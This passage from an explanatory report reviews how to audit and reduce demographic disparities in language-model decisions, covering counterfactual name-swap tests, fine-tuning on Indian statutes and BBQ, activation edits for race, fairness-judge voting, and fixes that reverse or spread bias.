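counterfactual gap: (30 − 18)/400 = +3 points before, (8 − 22)/400 = −3.5 points after

The flip rate has improved, but the model now disadvantages the claimant with the white-sounding name slightly more than it used to disadvantage the other claimant. An auditor who reported only the flip rate would miss this reversal and judge the change a success.

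The office also needs new files for the final test. If it tries ten wordings on the same 400 files and keeps the best, that wording's result will be partly due to chance. With the 8% noise floor from the earlier example, rerunning the audit changes the measured gap by an amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Even if none of the ten wordings had any effect, the best would on average appear to cut the gap from 3 points to about 0.8.

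To estimate the improvement, the auditor should take the difference in results between the two names for each file, subtract the difference after the change from the difference before it, and calculate a confidence interval for the average. A gap that was significant before the change and not significant afterwards isn't enough evidence of improvement, because a small random movement can produce that result.

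The new test should also use cues that the office didn't use when it chose the wording. Christian and Mazor stated race openly, so their results don't show whether the same instructions would affect a model's response to a name or a dialect. Tamkin and colleagues didn't test religion. The test files should be as long and detailed as those the agency handles, because instructions that work on a short paragraph can fail when the prompt contains realistic context.

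Finally, the auditor has to check that the model still makes good decisions. Some test files should have known correct answers, and others should come in two versions that differ in a fact that should change the recommendation, such as a stay of 21 days or 35. The auditor should also compare how many investigations the model recommends before and after the fix, since a model that recommends investigating everyone has no gap between names.

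## Can fine-tuning or editing the model remove the disparity?

Fine-tuning and editing can both reduce a disparity, and in some experiments they did so where instructions had failed. But the reductions don't reliably carry over to other groups, cues or prompt formats, and some fixes also changed how many people the model approved overall.

A developer can fine-tune a model on examples of the task, so that its answers depend more on the relevant facts. The developer can also use examples chosen for fairness, such as pairs of answers in which the worse one relies on a stereotype. Other methods leave the trained model unchanged and use software to alter its internal signals, or select among its answers, while it runs. Most of these methods require access to the model's internals, which an agency usually lacks if it rents a commercial model. Selecting among answers requires only the text the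 model writes.

### Training models to apply Indian statutes

*InSaAF* (Tripathi, Donakanti and colleagues, 2024) tested whether two small models, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA-2 7B, could tell if a criminal statute applies to what someone did. Each question contains one of 15 sections of the Indian Penal Code, a named person with a stated identity, and an action. In one example, a Marathi man called Prabodh plants a tree in a garden, and the model has to say whether the section on murder applies. The law and the action stayed the same while the person's identity varied across 32 regional groups, six religions, seven castes or two genders.

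Their fairness score is the share of cases in which the model gives the same answer for every identity of one type. They measure accuracy with F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the cases where the law applies and is usually right when it answers "yes". They then combine the two:

F1 = 2 × correct YES / (2 × correct YES + wrong YES + wrong NO)

Legal Safety Score = (1 + β²) × fairness × F1 / (fairness + β² × F1)

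A larger β gives fairness more weight. Tripathi and colleagues set β to 1, which makes the score low if either part is low.

Without the accuracy part, a useless model could get a perfect score. The right answer is "yes" for only 5.36% of the 37,194 test questions, or about 1,994. The table compares a model that always answers "no" with a hypothetical model that wrongly answers "yes" 399 times and wrongly answers "no" 399 times.

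| | Always answers "no" | Invented useful model |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness score | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Share of answers that are correct | 94.6% | 97.9% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Legal Safety Score | 0 | 0.85 |

Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-2 answered "no" to everything, so its fairness score was very high and its combined score was close to zero. An auditor who looked only at fairness would choose a model like this, which never finds a crime. The combined score depends on β, the weight given to fairness, and LLaMA-2's score rose towards 1 when β was very large.

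The fairness score also depends on the number of identities. If a model had an independent 1% chance of changing its answer for each identity, its answers would agree 98% of the time across two genders but only 72% of the time across 32 regional groups. A lower score for region than for gender is therefore weak evidence of more regional bias.

Tripathi and colleagues fine-tuned one version of each model on 14,805 questions that included identities, and another on 446 questions that included no identities and used the letter X in place of the name. They took the idea for the second version from John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", under which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. Both kinds of fine-tuning raised the combined score of both models, and they were about equally effective.

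The version trained without identities was given no examples of two groups being treated alike, so its improvement probably came from learning the task. This fits the police-call results, where a cue had little influence when the facts made the answer clear. But many of these questions are easy, and the training and test questions use the same 15 laws, so the result doesn't show how the models would handle an unfamiliar statute or an ambiguous case.

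Fine-tuning on the task also helps only if the examples are fair. Here the examples were designed so that the correct answer was the same for every identity. Real records may contain unequal decisions. Fine-tuning on housing records made one model much more accurate but also widened its gaps between groups.

### Training on examples chosen for fairness

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

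loss = −log σ( k × [ log(P(better) / P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) / P₀(worse)) ] )

P is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and P₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and k is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

Researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 3,847 questions about gender from BBQ, the stereotype benchmark, then tested them on other characteristics, including race and religion. With all the questions combined, accuracy rose for every characteristic, by an average of 14.5 percentage points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen.

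The results were worse for ambiguous questions, where all three models became significantly less accurate about physical appearance and Llama also became less accurate about sexual orientation and disability. An agency that checked only the combined results would have missed these declines. Paraschou and colleagues report no such decline for race or religion.

Some of Mistral's improvement came from following the answer format more often, not from fairer answers. Before training, it often failed to answer with a single letter as instructed, and training raised its share of valid answers by 7 to 8 percentage points on the race and religion questions. All the questions came from one benchmark, so the study doesn't show whether the training would change decisions about case files.

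### Neutralising race inside the model

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, tested an edit to a model's internal signals in hiring. They first gave models 111 real IT résumés with different names and one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a short prompt, the racial gaps were close to zero. When they added a description of the employer's culture from Meta's careers page and kept the same instructions, gaps in favour of Black applicants appeared. In three commercial models, the gaps stayed about the same size after they deleted the passages about diversity.

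The edit relies on the fact that a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Karvonen and Marks made it in four steps:

1. They ran short invented scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues' discrimination study through the model and averaged the activations separately for Black and white people.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and rescaled the result to get a "race direction", u.
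3. They calculated how far each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint, b.
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation v to that midpoint, at every token and in every layer.

edited v = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the race direction. If the white average is 3 and the Black average is 1, the edit moves an activation at 2.8 to the midpoint, 2, and leaves the parts of it unrelated to this direction unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender.

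The table shows the gap in interview rates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means Black applicants had the higher rate. The last column gives the edit's effect on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

| Model | Short prompt | With Meta's description | With description and edit | Change in exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | +1.9 | +11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
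| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | +10.3 | +0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.5 | +3.8 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | +0.5 | +2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

This is the best result for any fix that leaves the name in the file. The directions came from short invented scenarios but also worked on real résumés, and three of the four models lost little general knowledge.

The edit can also change the model's overall acceptance rate, which the exam doesn't measure. With Meta's description, Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0% after the edit. Karvonen and Marks say that such changes mainly reflect the correction of bias, but that can't explain this one, because the rate rose for both groups, from about 59% to 67% for Black applicants and from about 48% to 67% for white applicants. In Mistral, the edit closed the gap by lowering the Black applicants' rate from 46% to 33%, roughly where the white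 applicants' rate already was.

### Weighting answers by how fair the reasoning looks

*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) leaves the main model unchanged and uses a second, smaller model to judge its reasoning. The judge was trained on 255,000 reasoning steps that Llama models had written in response to BBQ questions. GPT-4o-mini labelled each step as biased or unbiased, and the judge learned to predict those labels.

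When a new case arrives, the main model writes 32 separate chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The judge scores every step between 0 and 1, and the average for a chain is its score, r. The answers then go to a weighted vote:

weight of a chain = e^(r/τ) / sum of e^(r/τ) over all 32 chains

The setting τ controls how much the fairness scores affect the vote. Suppose 20 chains classify a defendant as high-risk and each score 0.70, while 12 classify the defendant as low-risk and each score 0.93. A simple majority vote gives "high risk". With τ at 0.2, each low-risk chain counts about 3.2 times as much as a high-risk one, so "low risk" wins by roughly 38 to 20. A very large τ would restore the majority vote, and a very small one would count almost only the highest-scoring chains.

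Hall and colleagues tested the same judge on three tasks with Llama 3.2 3B as the main model:

| Task | Groups | Change in disparity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending (COMPAS) | Black and white defendants | False-positive disparity fell by 25% to 75% | About the same |
| Moderating online comments | Comments that mention Christians or Muslims | Combined error gap fell by more than 10 points, from over 60 | Rose by about 4 points |
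| Identifying a person's occupation | Men and women | Gap fell by more than 20% | About the same |

After the fix, the combined error gap (the difference in true-positive rates plus the difference in false-positive rates) was still large for religion. In another test, with Mistral 7B, the judge improved accuracy on the COMPAS records by more than 10% and narrowed the combined gap, but the difference in true-positive rates was larger than with an ordinary majority vote.

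These results are encouraging because they concern errors on real records and the judge had not been trained on any of the three tasks. The judge's training labels are a weakness, however. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators on 75% of a sample of steps, which Hall and colleagues call substantial, but two labellers would often agree by chance because most steps were unbiased. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.23 between GPT-4o-mini and the annotators, compared with 0.61 among the annotators themselves.

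A bigger limitation is that the judge can only detect bias that appears in the text. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either one. In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams because her military and technical experience would transfer well, and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military. A judge that looks for stereotypes would probably not flag either explanation.

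The judge can also penalise harmless reasoning. GPT-4o-mini sometimes labelled a step as biased just because it mentioned a group, even when the step only repeated a fact from the question. In an asylum claim based on religious persecution, good reasoning has to discuss the applicant's religion, so this method might give the best reasoning less weight.

### Can a fix create the opposite disparity?

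Fine-tuning or editing the model can remove the disparity. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had Gemma 2B make admissions decisions about invented university applicants whose names signalled their race. To find the part of the model's activations that carried race, they copied values from one applicant to another and looked for those that changed the decision in the same way as changing the name. They then replaced those values with an average over all the races.

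| Gemma 2B, admissions | Admitted, white names | Admitted, Black names | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 62.0% | 49.8% | 13.5 |
| After the edit | 57.5% | 62.8% | 5.8 |

The bias score measures how much decisions about the same applicant vary with race, regardless of which race benefits. Averaging the race information cut the score by more than half, but a 12-point advantage for white applicants became a 5-point disadvantage. When Nguyen and Tan instead deleted the race information in a similar hiring task, the score fell to zero because the model rejected everyone.

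The edit by Karvonen and Marks also reversed some gaps. With one of the four instructions, Mistral favoured Black applicants by 14.4 points before the edit and white applicants by 3.2 points after it. The new gap is much smaller and may be due to chance, since it amounts to seven résumés out of 222 per group. If models overcorrect in hiring, as Törnberg suspected, ordinary training has had a similar effect.

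### Do the gains carry over?

The evidence is mixed on whether edits carry over to new tasks and formats. Nguyen and Tan found that an edit based on admissions also reduced Gemma's bias in hiring. But when they presented the admissions profile as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit cut the share of applicants admitted from 41% to about 4%. Karvonen and Marks had better results when they moved from invented scenarios to résumés. Their models were much larger, and they changed activations along a single direction for race, while Nguyen and Tan changed 500 dimensions. Either difference might explain the better results, but neither study tested this. An agency should repeat its audit whenever it changes the layout of its files, even if the task stays the same.

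An edit can work on cues it wasn't built from if the model represents them in a similar way to the original ones. Karvonen and Marks replaced applicants' names with membership of a college's alumni network, a cue they hadn't used to build their edit. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured applicants from two historically Black colleges over those from two mostly white ones by 7.6 points. Afterwards, it favoured those from the mostly white colleges by 2.2 points. None of these studies tested dialect. Edits may not work as well there, since Hofmann and colleagues found that covert prejudice persisted in a model trained on human feedback.

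A fix aimed at one group can harm others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four methods on ten small models, targeting race, religion, gender or profession each time. The methods included editing activations, editing the model's weights and giving fairness instructions. The researchers scored each model on how well it recognised sensible sentences and how evenly it treated stereotypes and their opposites. The score for the targeted category improved significantly in 20.6% of cases, while scores for the other categories worsened significantly in 31.5%.

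Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest declines among the untargeted categories. Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent religion together with race and gender, but they also point out that their test had only 78 questions about religion, compared with 976 about race. The religion scores were therefore much noisier. Some of the declines also reflect a loss of basic language ability rather than more bias.

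Of the studies that tested fixes on decisions about people's cases, only *InSaAF* varied a person's religion. Karvonen and Marks's edit for race and gender has no equivalent for religion, so a dispatch centre that wanted to stop the mention of a hijab from changing a call's priority would have to build and test one. The edited model would be unsuitable for asylum claims based on religion, because those decisions have to take religion into account.
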